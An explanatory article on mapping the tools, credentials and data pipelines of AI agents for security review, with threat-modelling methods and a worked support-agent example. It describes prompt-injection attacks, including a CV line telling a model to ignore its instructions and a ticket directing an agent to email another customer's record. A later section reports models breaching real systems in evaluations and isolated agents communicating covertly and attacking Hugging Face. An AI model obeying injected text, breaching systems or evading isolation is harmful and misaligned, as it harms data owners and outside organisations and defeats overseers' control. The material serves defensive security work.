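# Documenting the access paths, tool permissions and data pipelines of agentic AI systems

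## What has to be known about an AI agent before its security can be judged?

An agentic AI system, or AI agent, consists of one or more AI models that plan and act through tools, with access to data and memory and without a human directing each step. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices and answer customers. A chatbot that only returns text can mislead its reader, but an agent can also send emails, change records or make payments, so the harm it can do depends heavily on its connections to other systems. Usually, the developer who builds the agent knows some of those connections, the deployer who attaches it to real data knows others, and outside vendors may know what their own tools can reach, so a security reviewer needs all of this information in one record.

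### The agent loop

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts of an agent: a large language model (LLM), a system prompt that defines the agent's function, a memory of past interactions and data, and a set of tools. A tool is a function or service the model can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a code runner. Ordinary software, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the harness, connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where they run.

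The parts work in a loop. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads at that step: the system prompt, the user's request, the list of tools, earlier results and anything retrieved from memory. The model reads the context and produces text. When that text names a tool and supplies arguments, the harness makes the call. The tool acts on another system under a credential, which is a key, token or account that lets the agent or one of its tools authenticate there. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model reads again.

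Wu and colleagues give the example of booking a flight. The agent picks a travel reservation tool, takes the traveller's name and date of birth from memory, perhaps asks the user for a card number, and makes the booking. The model only emits a request and has no direct contact with the airline's system. What happens next depends on what the harness passes on and what the credential permits.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to servers offering tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) divides the work between hosts (the LLM applications), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers. The maintainers' July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are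 running, because build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the figure suggests that the protocol has become common infrastructure.

Each tool has a tool descriptor, which gives the model the tool's name, a text description and an input format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how tools are called. The client first requests the descriptors from the server. The model then selects a tool based on the descriptors and the user's prompt, the client sends the call with its arguments, and the server returns a result. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, though the protocol cannot enforce this.

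None of the listed fields in a tool definition identifies the credential the tool uses or the data that credential gives access to. The list of tools can also vary with the credential, because a server may return only the tools the caller has permission to use. A reviewer who lists the tools with an administrator's token may therefore get a different list from the one the agent receives.

### Credentials and their scope

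A credential's scope is the set of operations and data it permits, and it can be far wider than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting service GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of access token that carries the scope "repo", the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all of the user's repositories. Fixing a bug in one repository needs a small fraction of that access.

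The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, holds that a program or person should have only the permissions its function requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents make this principle hard to follow because their value lies in flexible execution, which tempts developers to expose many tools and broad credentials from the start. Wu and colleagues add that an agent can use only the resources visible to it, so designers often show it everything. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries issued in May 2026, gives as examples of excessive access a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

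"Permission" can also mean several things at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates five questions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains (which recipient, which file, what amount), how much data the tool returns to the model, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. An email tool may look harmless in a list of tools but not once a reviewer checks which recipients it accepts.

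### Where separate systems meet

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) isolates servers from one another by design. According to its architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and gathers context from all its clients. But the model reads the servers' output together and can copy any of it into the next call.

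The protocol's advice on tool design relies on this copying. In its example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model passes to a second tool that adds an item. The model can copy a customer's home address or a sentence written by a stranger in the same way. An agent that has tools for both a document store and an email service therefore connects them, even if they share no account or network link.

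A data pipeline is the route data takes from its source through retrieval, the model's context, memory and tools to its destination. The data may cross a trust boundary, a line where data or control passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. For example, data crosses one when it passes from a public web page into a company's agent. An access path is a chain of links through the agent, its tools and its credentials by which information or influence can pass from one point to another. Unlike most data pipelines, an access path may be unintended.

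Memory can make these routes span more than one session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which text enters long-term memory in one session and alters the agent's behaviour in another, possibly weeks later. The first step looks like a normal memory write and the second like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

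### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input, often in a document or web page, that the model treats as an instruction instead of as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

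Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by ensuring that the database engine can never interpret a user's text as a command. An LLM has no such separation between commands and data, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Chu describes the same weakness in agent design. The developer's instructions should take priority over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's, with text from the environment last. Yet tool outputs typically enter the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them, and most implementations implicitly treat them as reliable.

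Developers can make an attack harder by training models to prefer genuine instructions or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks the problem may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof. A reviewer who accepts it will spend less time on whether an attacker can manipulate the model and more on what the attacker could access by doing so.

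Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before LLMs. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without the privilege induces to act for them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its own permission and the user's command, but no way to specify which one it was using.

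Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Someone reading only the program would have found no mistake, and someone reading only the permission list probably wouldn't have either. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it, so that the user's output could go only where the user had the right to send it. An LLM agent is a harder case because requests from every source mix in its context, and the model cannot dependably tie each one to the authority of whoever made it. This is why David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable".

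The six agencies apply the pattern to an agent that handles procurement approvals and vendor communications. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates its permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and issues crafted requests, which the agent carries out with its own privileges. The attacker can now modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, and the audit log looks legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. It does show the problem with rating tools one at a time, because the compromised tool was low-risk on its own and the damage came from the privileges of the agent that used it.

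### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the systems its tools can reach. This is often more than its direct permissions allow. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives the example of agents that cannot read sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access to it. The paper also counts the other agents that an agent can influence as part of its effective authority. It treats every configured channel between two agents as two-way, because even a channel meant only for delegating work sends back results, which can carry an injected instruction.

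OpenAI usefully distinguishes what an agent can reach from its "effective blast radius", the harm that remains possible once controls are in force. In its example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send, but doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records or disclosing them through another permitted route.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "effective authority" more narrowly, to mean what a governance system allows at a given moment within a ceiling that the responsible person or organisation has declared. The paper writes $K_g$ for the set of actions that agent $g$ can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment. A research agent may be able to construct a valid order to a stockbroker, which puts the order in $K_g$, while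 its effective authority excludes placing it. The narrow sense suits someone who designs controls, but a reviewer who asks what an attacker could obtain needs the wide sense. That sense starts from $K_g$, adds the consequences in other systems, and subtracts only what a working control blocks.

### Declared, granted and used permissions

Accurate descriptions of an agent's permissions can differ, depending on whether they cover declared, granted or used permissions. Declared permissions are those listed in the documentation, granted permissions are those that credentials and configuration allow, and used permissions are those the logs show the agent exercising. Suppose the documentation for the GitHub assistant lists bug fixes in one repository. Its token grants write access to every repository the user can reach, and a month of logs might show the assistant using five tools in two of them.

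Declared and granted permissions differ partly because different people set them. Whoever writes the documentation describes the agent's purpose, but the service that issues the credential defines the available scopes, and even the narrowest may be too broad. The six agencies also blame misconfiguration and roles that an agent inherits unintentionally. Timing can widen the gap too, because if a system checks entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that no longer holds.

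The permissions an agent is granted differ from those it uses because nobody can list in advance everything it will need. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that phone apps declare their permissions beforehand and users then grant them. That works when a program's behaviour is fairly fixed, but an agent decides what to do while it runs. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that permissions granted at installation suit agents poorly, and that asking every time would tire users and defeat the purpose of automation. Giving an agent too much or too little access was also a common error among the 205 participants in their study. They also trained a model to predict users' decisions, and it was right 85.1% of the time.

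An agent can also use a permission that nobody declared, because its credential allows it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's limits, but renewing contracts is not part of its task. Because the permission it uses matches the one it was granted, a check of credentials alone would not flag the renewal.

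The agencies warn that tools may act outside the boundary that the agent's operator monitors, so logs may not record every permission the agent has used.

### A support agent as an example

In a hypothetical example, a company with 50,000 customers uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads incoming tickets, looks up the people who wrote them, answers by email and books appointments. It has four tools.

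| Tool | What it does | Access behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Returns the text of support tickets, which customers write | The ticket system |
| Customer lookup | Returns a customer's record | A service account that can read all 50,000 customer records |
| Email sender | Sends a message with the recipient, subject and text that the model supplies | The company's email service |
| Scheduler | Finds free times and books appointments | Its own token, for calendars and for reading a staff mailbox |

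A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The company runs the first three tools itself. The scheduler comes from an outside vendor, and its token stays on the vendor's side. The agent's harness sends the scheduler a request and receives an answer without handling the token.

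## How can a simplified architecture diagram hide a weakness?

An architecture diagram shows the main parts of a system and the connections between them. Security reviews often start from one, because engineers, managers and outside experts can all read it and agree on what they are discussing. A diagram has to leave out details to stay readable, and with an AI agent those details can determine what an attacker could reach.

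### Data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Security reviews usually use data flow diagrams, which software engineers already used widely in the 1970s and 1980s. These diagrams have four kinds of element: external entities (people or outside systems), processes that act on data, data stores, and data flows (drawn as arrows). Security engineers add a fifth kind, trust boundaries.

Threat modelling means examining a design from an attacker's point of view to find flaws early. The most popular method is Microsoft's STRIDE, named for the six threats on its checklist: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can trace back), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) describes three steps: analysts draw the data flow diagram, go through its elements or interactions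 looking for threats, and then rank and document what they find. Each threat applies only to certain kinds of element, such as spoofing to processes and external entities, and tampering to processes, data stores and data flows. If the diagram leaves out an element, the analysts therefore won't check it for threats.

### The support agent in six boxes

A simple diagram of the customer-support agent has six boxes: the customer, the ticket reader, the agent, the customer lookup, the email sender and the scheduler. Five arrows connect them:

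1. from the customer to the ticket reader, carrying the text of a ticket
2. from the ticket reader to the agent, carrying the same text
3. from the customer lookup to the agent, carrying a customer's record
4. from the agent to the email sender, carrying a reply
5. from the agent to the scheduler, carrying a booking request

The drawing has about as much detail as reviewers like. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) reports a rule of thumb of half a dozen boxes from security experts at Microsoft. An analyst using the STRIDE checklist would also find real problems in the drawing. Somebody could pose as a customer, a record could go to the wrong person, and a flood of tickets could stall the agent.

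However, the drawing omits the credentials. The third arrow is labelled "a customer's record", which is accurate for any single call, but the service account behind it can read all 50,000 records. The arrow would look the same if the account could read only one. The fourth arrow also does not show that the model chooses the recipient of each email.

The diagram shows nothing beyond the scheduler, but the vendor's token also gives access to a staff mailbox. The company's harness never handles that token, so an engineer could draw the diagram accurately from the harness's configuration and still leave out the mailbox.

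The fifth arrow points only one way, although the scheduler also sends an answer back to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that a two-way connection lets a tool send arbitrary instructions back to the model. If the scheduler's answer quotes a message from the staff mailbox, anyone who can write to that mailbox could get an instruction to the model without opening a ticket.

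The single box for the agent also hides the shared context. No arrow runs from the customer lookup to the email sender, but the model can copy any record it has read into any email it writes. The drawing has no data store for memory either, so a reader can't tell whether text from one ticket might affect the agent's answer to another.

The six agencies describe a hypothetical case very close to this one. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on cached authorisation decisions, so it can call sensitive account-management functions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A six-box diagram could include the scheduling component but omit the cached decisions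 and the weak separation between the agents.

### What the notation cannot express

The company could add the mailbox, a memory store and the missing return arrows to the diagram. Sion and colleagues argue that some problems would remain, because the notation cannot express certain facts. They illustrate this with a diagram of a hospital information system that sends patient data to a cloud service.

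Their first complaint is that trust boundaries can mean different things. In the hospital diagram, some boundaries show where machines are located and another marks a different level of privilege. A boundary can also stand for an assumption about where the attacker is. A boundary around the support agent's three in-house tools might mean that the company runs them or that it trusts what they return. The company runs the ticket reader but can't trust what it returns, because customers write the tickets.

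Data flow diagrams also describe data only by a label on an arrow. A reader can't tell how sensitive the data is, whether two arrows carry the same data, or whether the receiver treats it as code. In the hospital diagram, a database query, which is code, has the same kind of arrow as a patient's health data. This gap matters more for an agent because an LLM may treat any text in its context as an instruction. A designer could mark the database query as code, but would have to mark every arrow into the agent the same way.

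The other two shortcomings concern software dependencies and deployment. The hospital relies on a lower layer of software to encrypt a connection, but the diagram can record that dependence only by labeling an arrow "encrypted". The diagram also lacks deployment information, such as where each process runs, which engineers need to decide where to put access controls.

Sion and colleagues acknowledge that the notation is quick to learn, works for any technology, and lets an analyst break a process into smaller ones when more detail is needed. A richer notation would support more systematic analysis but would be harder to adopt.

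Adam Shostack, whose threat modelling textbook the paper cites, recommended the paper but disputed its question. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he objected to the idea that "enough" has a single definition for everybody, and urged readers to consider how the trade-offs work for their own organisation. He also proposed a fourth meaning for a trust boundary: the separation of principals (parties with their own identity and interests) by some control, such as a login check.

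On this view, the six boxes may be enough for a first meeting where people need to agree on what the support agent does, but not for deciding whether the service account should read 50,000 records, because the diagram shows neither the account nor the number. Sion and colleagues anticipate the defence that a diagram only starts a conversation. They reply that the missing information still has to be kept somewhere, and that in the worst case only the people who attended remember it. Their position paper uses one example to show what the notation can't express, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss a threat as a result.

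### Diagrams and the software they describe

A diagram can also be wrong about what it does show. Abi-Antoun and colleagues studied this at Microsoft, where one large project had more than 1,400 completed threat-modelling diagrams. Developers drew the diagrams, sometimes during the security review, so a diagram often recorded how its developer thought the system worked.

The researchers built a tool that derived a second diagram from the compiled program. It started with a list of which functions called which others and used rules to turn those calls into diagram elements. For example, a call to a Windows function for the Registry, a database of settings, became a flow to a data store named "Registry". The tool then compared this diagram with the developer's and labelled each flow "convergent" if it was in both, "divergent" if only in the program's diagram, and "absent" if only in the developer's.

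Even the diagram for Minesweeper, a small game that came with Windows, lacked two entry points. One was the Registry and the other was Game Explorer, which enforced parental controls.

The second case was part of a large operating system under development. The researchers first grouped the program's functions without help from its developers, and the comparison gave 11 convergences, 44 divergences and 30 absences. After an hour's meeting with one developer and some emails with another, they could account for every difference by regrouping functions, making small changes to the diagram or recording harmless exceptions. One difference arose because a process was saving its settings by launching another program, which then wrote to the Registry. This was not a security flaw, but the researchers thought the threat model should have mentioned it.

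The threat model for a third program, which implements the Domain Name System, referred to program files that no longer existed. The tool produced an approximate replacement in a few minutes. The replacement contained an unexpected flow, which the researchers traced to a function whose documentation discouraged its use because of security loopholes, and the developers agreed to act.

The tests show that a comparison can find omissions that a review of the drawing alone would miss, but the number of differences isn't very informative until someone who knows the system has gone through them. The tests covered only three programs and were run by the people who designed the tool, so they can't establish how often diagrams are wrong.

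Agents would be harder to check this way. In the operating-system case, the tool could see that one program launched another but not the arguments it passed. For an email tool, those arguments matter most because they contain the recipient and the text. The researchers' automated security checks also didn't track when less trusted data could influence a more trusted element that failed to validate it, which is roughly what happens in prompt injection. Because an agent chooses its calls while it runs, a reviewer has to compare the diagram with logs as well as code.

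### Diagram methods for AI systems

Several researchers have kept the data flow diagram and extended the list of threats. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE and automates the analysis, using vision models to read the architecture diagram and a language model to reason about the threats. This could save a lot of work, but the analysis still starts from the diagram. If the support agent's diagram omits the staff mailbox, the software is no more likely than a human analyst to consider it.

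A trial on a working product gives some idea of what such methods miss. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies three AI-aware methods to a small company's business intelligence system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of LLMs. The system's diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The paper compares the results with a list of the ten main threats to LLM applications from the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation.

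All three methods identified data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information, and two also identified prompt injection. None identified supply-chain vulnerabilities, which come from third-party components, or excessive agency, which is giving a model too much power to act without oversight. In the support agent, these two categories would cover the vendor's scheduler and the service account with 50,000 records.

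The diagrams may not be the main cause. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues blame the supply-chain gap on the methods' threat catalogues as well as their notation, and a catalogue entry for excessive agency might have prompted the analysts to look for it. The study also covers only one system, and the researchers themselves judged which threats matched which OWASP category. The methods still helped the company's developers. One of the seven who reviewed the results called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught data leakage through cloud services on its own.

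### Richer models and what they cost

Linking the diagram to other models can supply the missing information without changing the drawing. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, including Shostack and Sion, took this approach in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (2020). They argued against making the diagrams more complicated because people would stop using them. Their software connects each process to separate models of the users, their tasks, the system's goals and the obstacles to those goals. It then follows each sequence of data flows and reports where human error or an unresolved problem could make the data unreliable.

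Faily and colleagues tried their method on a partial specification of a fictional water company, based on a real one, in which an overworked technician updates the software on remote equipment. Their analysis software found five sequences of flows. It marked four as open to error by the technician, and one because nobody had dealt with the possibility that an alarm might not be sent. The diagram had only 7 data flows, but the models behind it contained 28 goals, 17 obstacles and 11 assets. Faily and colleagues acknowledge that small or poorly resourced teams may be unable to maintain such models. As tested, the method considers only people who cause harm by accident.

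A more formal proposal tracks information instead of data. Rehms, Köpsell and colleagues (2023), in *Information Inference Diagrams*, give each entity $e$ a set $\mathcal{I}(e)$ of the information available to it. For a flow $f$ from entity $a$ to entity $b$, with $\mathcal{I}(f)$ as the information the flow can carry, their basic rule amounts to

$$\mathcal{I}(a) \cap \mathcal{I}(f) \subseteq \mathcal{I}(b).$$

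In words, if $a$ has a piece of information and the flow can carry it, then $b$ has it too. An analyst can add rules for what an entity could infer and requirements for what it must never learn. For the support agent, the company might require that no customer learns the contents of staff mail. If the scheduler has access to staff mail, and the flows from there to the agent, the email sender and the customer can carry any text, the requirement fails in the model. But the analyst can include the mailbox in the model only if they know about it.

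System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moves further from the data flow diagram. Safety engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. It treats a system as a set of controllers that issue control actions and receive feedback, and looks for accidents that can happen even when every component works as intended. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then models the control structure. The third step is to find unsafe control actions, and the fourth is to work out scenarios that could cause them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist for the third step that covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early.

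In the support agent, the model is a controller, a call to the email sender is a control action and the tools' results are feedback. An email could be incorrect because it contains another customer's record, or out of sequence because the agent sent it before checking who was asking. The analyst then looks for possible causes, such as misleading text in the scheduler's reply. The six-box diagram had no arrow for that reply, but the method requires the analyst to include it.

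The six agencies recommend STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, for agentic systems, and a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents. They do so because the risks often come from interactions between components, which analyzing one component at a time will miss. They present the methods as preparation for future risks and give no results from using them on an agent.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work correctly.

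Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by listing the people the agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could damage it. To protect the user's privacy, they derived a rule that an email must exclude anything private to people other than its recipient. They then described the agent in Alloy, a language for checking formal models, and had the software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found private data reaching an outside email address when the rules were absent, but found no violations once they were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. These results apply to the formal model. When they published, the researchers had not yet built the component that would check a real agent's calls, and the rules depend on correct labels for which data is private.

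*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to another kind of AI system, an LLM-based tool that carries out safety analyses. The control structure includes the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards included an unlogged model call and a tampered system description that steers the analysis, which is close to prompt injection.

This analysis takes time. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The support agent also has five components, counting the model and its four tools, but probably fewer control actions. A company might accept that effort for an agent that issues refunds but not for one that only books appointments. Even a complete analysis depends on what the analyst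 knows, and one who doesn't know that the scheduler can read staff mail will leave that access out of an STPA model too.

### Assumed boundaries that did not hold

In July 2026 two AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into practice systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) notes on his blog that the earliest incident took place in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third-party evaluation environment. The models' instructions had described a simulation with no internet access (Tarre, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real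 systems in tests*, 2026). According to Anthropic, someone had mistakenly left the environment connected (eWeek, *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured*, 2026).

According to the instructions, the evaluation environment had no access to the public internet, but its configuration allowed it. A diagram based on the instructions would have shown a boundary that didn't exist. Anthropic found the three incidents in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, but that figure doesn't measure how many environments had an open connection, because a model may have had internet access without using it to break into anything.

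METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be fully isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's records, but its data missed a small part of the activity, and it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts.

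All the agents installed software from one internal package repository. As METR understands it, the repository's design did not explicitly keep different users' activity separate, so the isolation between agents depended on an assumption about a component they shared. A simplified diagram could easily hide this. It would probably show one agent, the repository and an arrow between them. That is accurate for each agent, but a diagram with only one agent can't show a route from one agent to another.

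OpenAI had also assumed a boundary between the agents and the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's models got around the controls meant to enforce it. OpenAI's technical report attributes this to a previously unknown vulnerability in the repository, which nobody could have put in a diagram beforehand.

The link between the agents, by contrast, had left traces before July. OpenAI's technical report dates their first unexpected communication through the repository to May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A diagram with the shared repository at its centre might have made the risk easier to understand,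 but OpenAI's staff already knew that agents were communicating, so the incident is not evidence that a better diagram would have prevented the attack.

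## How are an agent's access paths mapped?

An access graph maps the people, systems and data around an agent, with a line wherever information or influence can pass from one to another. It resembles a data flow diagram but also includes the credentials and the systems behind each tool. A program can search the graph for unintended routes. In the support agent's graph, one such route runs from a stranger's ticket to another customer's record and then out by email.

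### Drawing the graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. For an agent, the nodes are identities (users, service accounts and the agent itself), tools, credentials, data stores, and outside parties such as customers and vendors. A reviewer can start with the tools the agent can call, find the credential behind each one, and then check what else that credential gives access to. For the support agent, this last step adds the staff mailbox to the graph.

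The reviewer then draws an edge for each read, write, call or delegation that the agent's credentials permit, even if the agent has never used that permission or the company never authorised the action. The map includes these actions because an attacker who manipulates the agent can do whatever its credentials allow.

Edges point in the direction in which information moves. A database lookup needs two, since a query goes out and a record comes back, and so does the scheduler. Each edge has a label that gives the credential and its scope. To save space, this list for the support agent joins some edges into chains:

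| Link | What can pass | Credential and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Customer → ticket system → ticket reader → agent | Any text a customer writes | The ticket reader's access to the ticket system |
| Agent ↔ customer lookup ↔ customer records | A query out, a record back | A service account that can read all 50,000 records |
| Agent → email sender → any address | Any text the model writes | The company's email service; the model chooses the recipient |
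| Agent ↔ scheduler | A booking request out, a reply back | The harness's access to the vendor's service |
| Scheduler ↔ calendars and staff mailbox | Appointments and staff messages | The vendor's token, which the harness never handles |
| Anyone who writes to staff → staff mailbox | Any message | None needed |

Authority and information follow different routes, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping a graph of each. The authority graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while the information graph records where content came from and where it can flow. A customer has no authority over other customers' records, so the authority graph has no route from the customer to those records. The information graph does have one, because the customer's text reaches a model that can call the lookup. Prompt injection exploits this difference, so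 a reviewer who maps only authority will miss the risk.

Finally, the reviewer marks three kinds of node or edge: untrusted sources, sensitive stores and outward channels. The support agent's untrusted sources are the ticket text and the scheduler's replies. Its sensitive stores are the customer records and the staff mailbox. Information can leave through the email sender or the scheduler, which sends booking requests to the vendor's servers.

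### Reachability

A node $y$ is reachable from a node $x$, written $x \leadsto y$, if following edges in their direction leads from $x$ to $y$. To find every node reachable from $x$, a program lists the nodes one edge away, then the nodes one edge from those, and continues until it finds no new nodes. It examines each edge at most once, so the search is quick even for a large graph.

For an attacker to steal data by prompt injection, the graph must contain an untrusted source $u$, a sensitive store $s$ and an outward channel $o$ such that

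$$u \leadsto s \quad \text{and} \quad s \leadsto o.$$

The first condition means the attacker's text can affect what the agent requests from the store. The second means the store's contents can leave the system. Suppose an attacker opens a ticket with instructions for the agent to look up a named customer and email the details to an outside address. The ticket reader passes the text to the model, which calls the lookup, receives the record and puts it into an email.

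This route goes through the agent twice, on the way to the records and on the way out. A program that lists only paths without repeated nodes would miss it, which is a good reason to test the two conditions separately.

None of these permissions looks alarming alone, because a support agent has to read tickets, look up customers and answer them. If the agent could read tickets and records but could not send anything out, the attacker's text might confuse the model, but the record would stay inside the company. Chu describes this as a general property of attacks on agents, where the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions rather than any single one.

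### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* to warn people who connect tools to a language model. The three ingredients are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily steal the data from an agent that has all three.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. But no vendor can do this for a user who combines one company's document tool with another's email tool, which MCP encourages.

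An outward channel can also be hard to recognise. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even to load an image, and any link the agent gives a user to click. A single product can supply all three ingredients. In his example, GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that an attacker might have written, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed their contents. A reviewer should therefore mark each operation within a tool separately, since one mark per tool would hide this combination.

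Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule, drawing on Willison's post and a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

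The support agent has all three, so the company would have to remove or supervise one. It could accept tickets only from trusted senders, but then most customers would get no help. It could remove the agent's access to customer records and have it answer only general questions. Or it could restrict what the agent sends. Meta suggests allowing only trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Letting the agent reply only to the ticket's author wouldn't be enough, because the author may be the attacker.

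Including "change state" makes the third property broader than Willison's. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta covers only data theft, and prompt injection can do other damage. For example, an attacker could make the support agent cancel appointments without obtaining any data.

However, he soon objected, in a comment posted as simonw, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe". That combination can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta writes that an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent with nothing sensitive to reach, and gives a test environment as an example. That seems right for an isolated test environment but not for an agent that can post messages in a company's name. A reviewer can cover the gap by also searching for every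 route from an untrusted source to an action that changes state.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design following the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Neither Meta nor Willison measured how many attacks their advice would prevent.

Both rules assume that filters will not stop a determined attacker, and there is better evidence for that assumption. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) with attacks that adapted after each failure. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than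 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers, drawn from 500 participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund, beat all 12. The results show what persistent attackers can do, so they are better suited to a worst-case analysis than to estimating how often ordinary attacks succeed.

### Counting the support agent's combinations

With two untrusted sources, two sensitive stores and two outward channels, the support agent has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to check. When everything passes through one model's context, the usual worst-case assumption is that any source can influence any call. Under that assumption, all eight combinations satisfy the two reachability conditions. The company can use the count to compare design changes.

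| Change | Untrusted sources | Sensitive stores | Outward channels | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Block email | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
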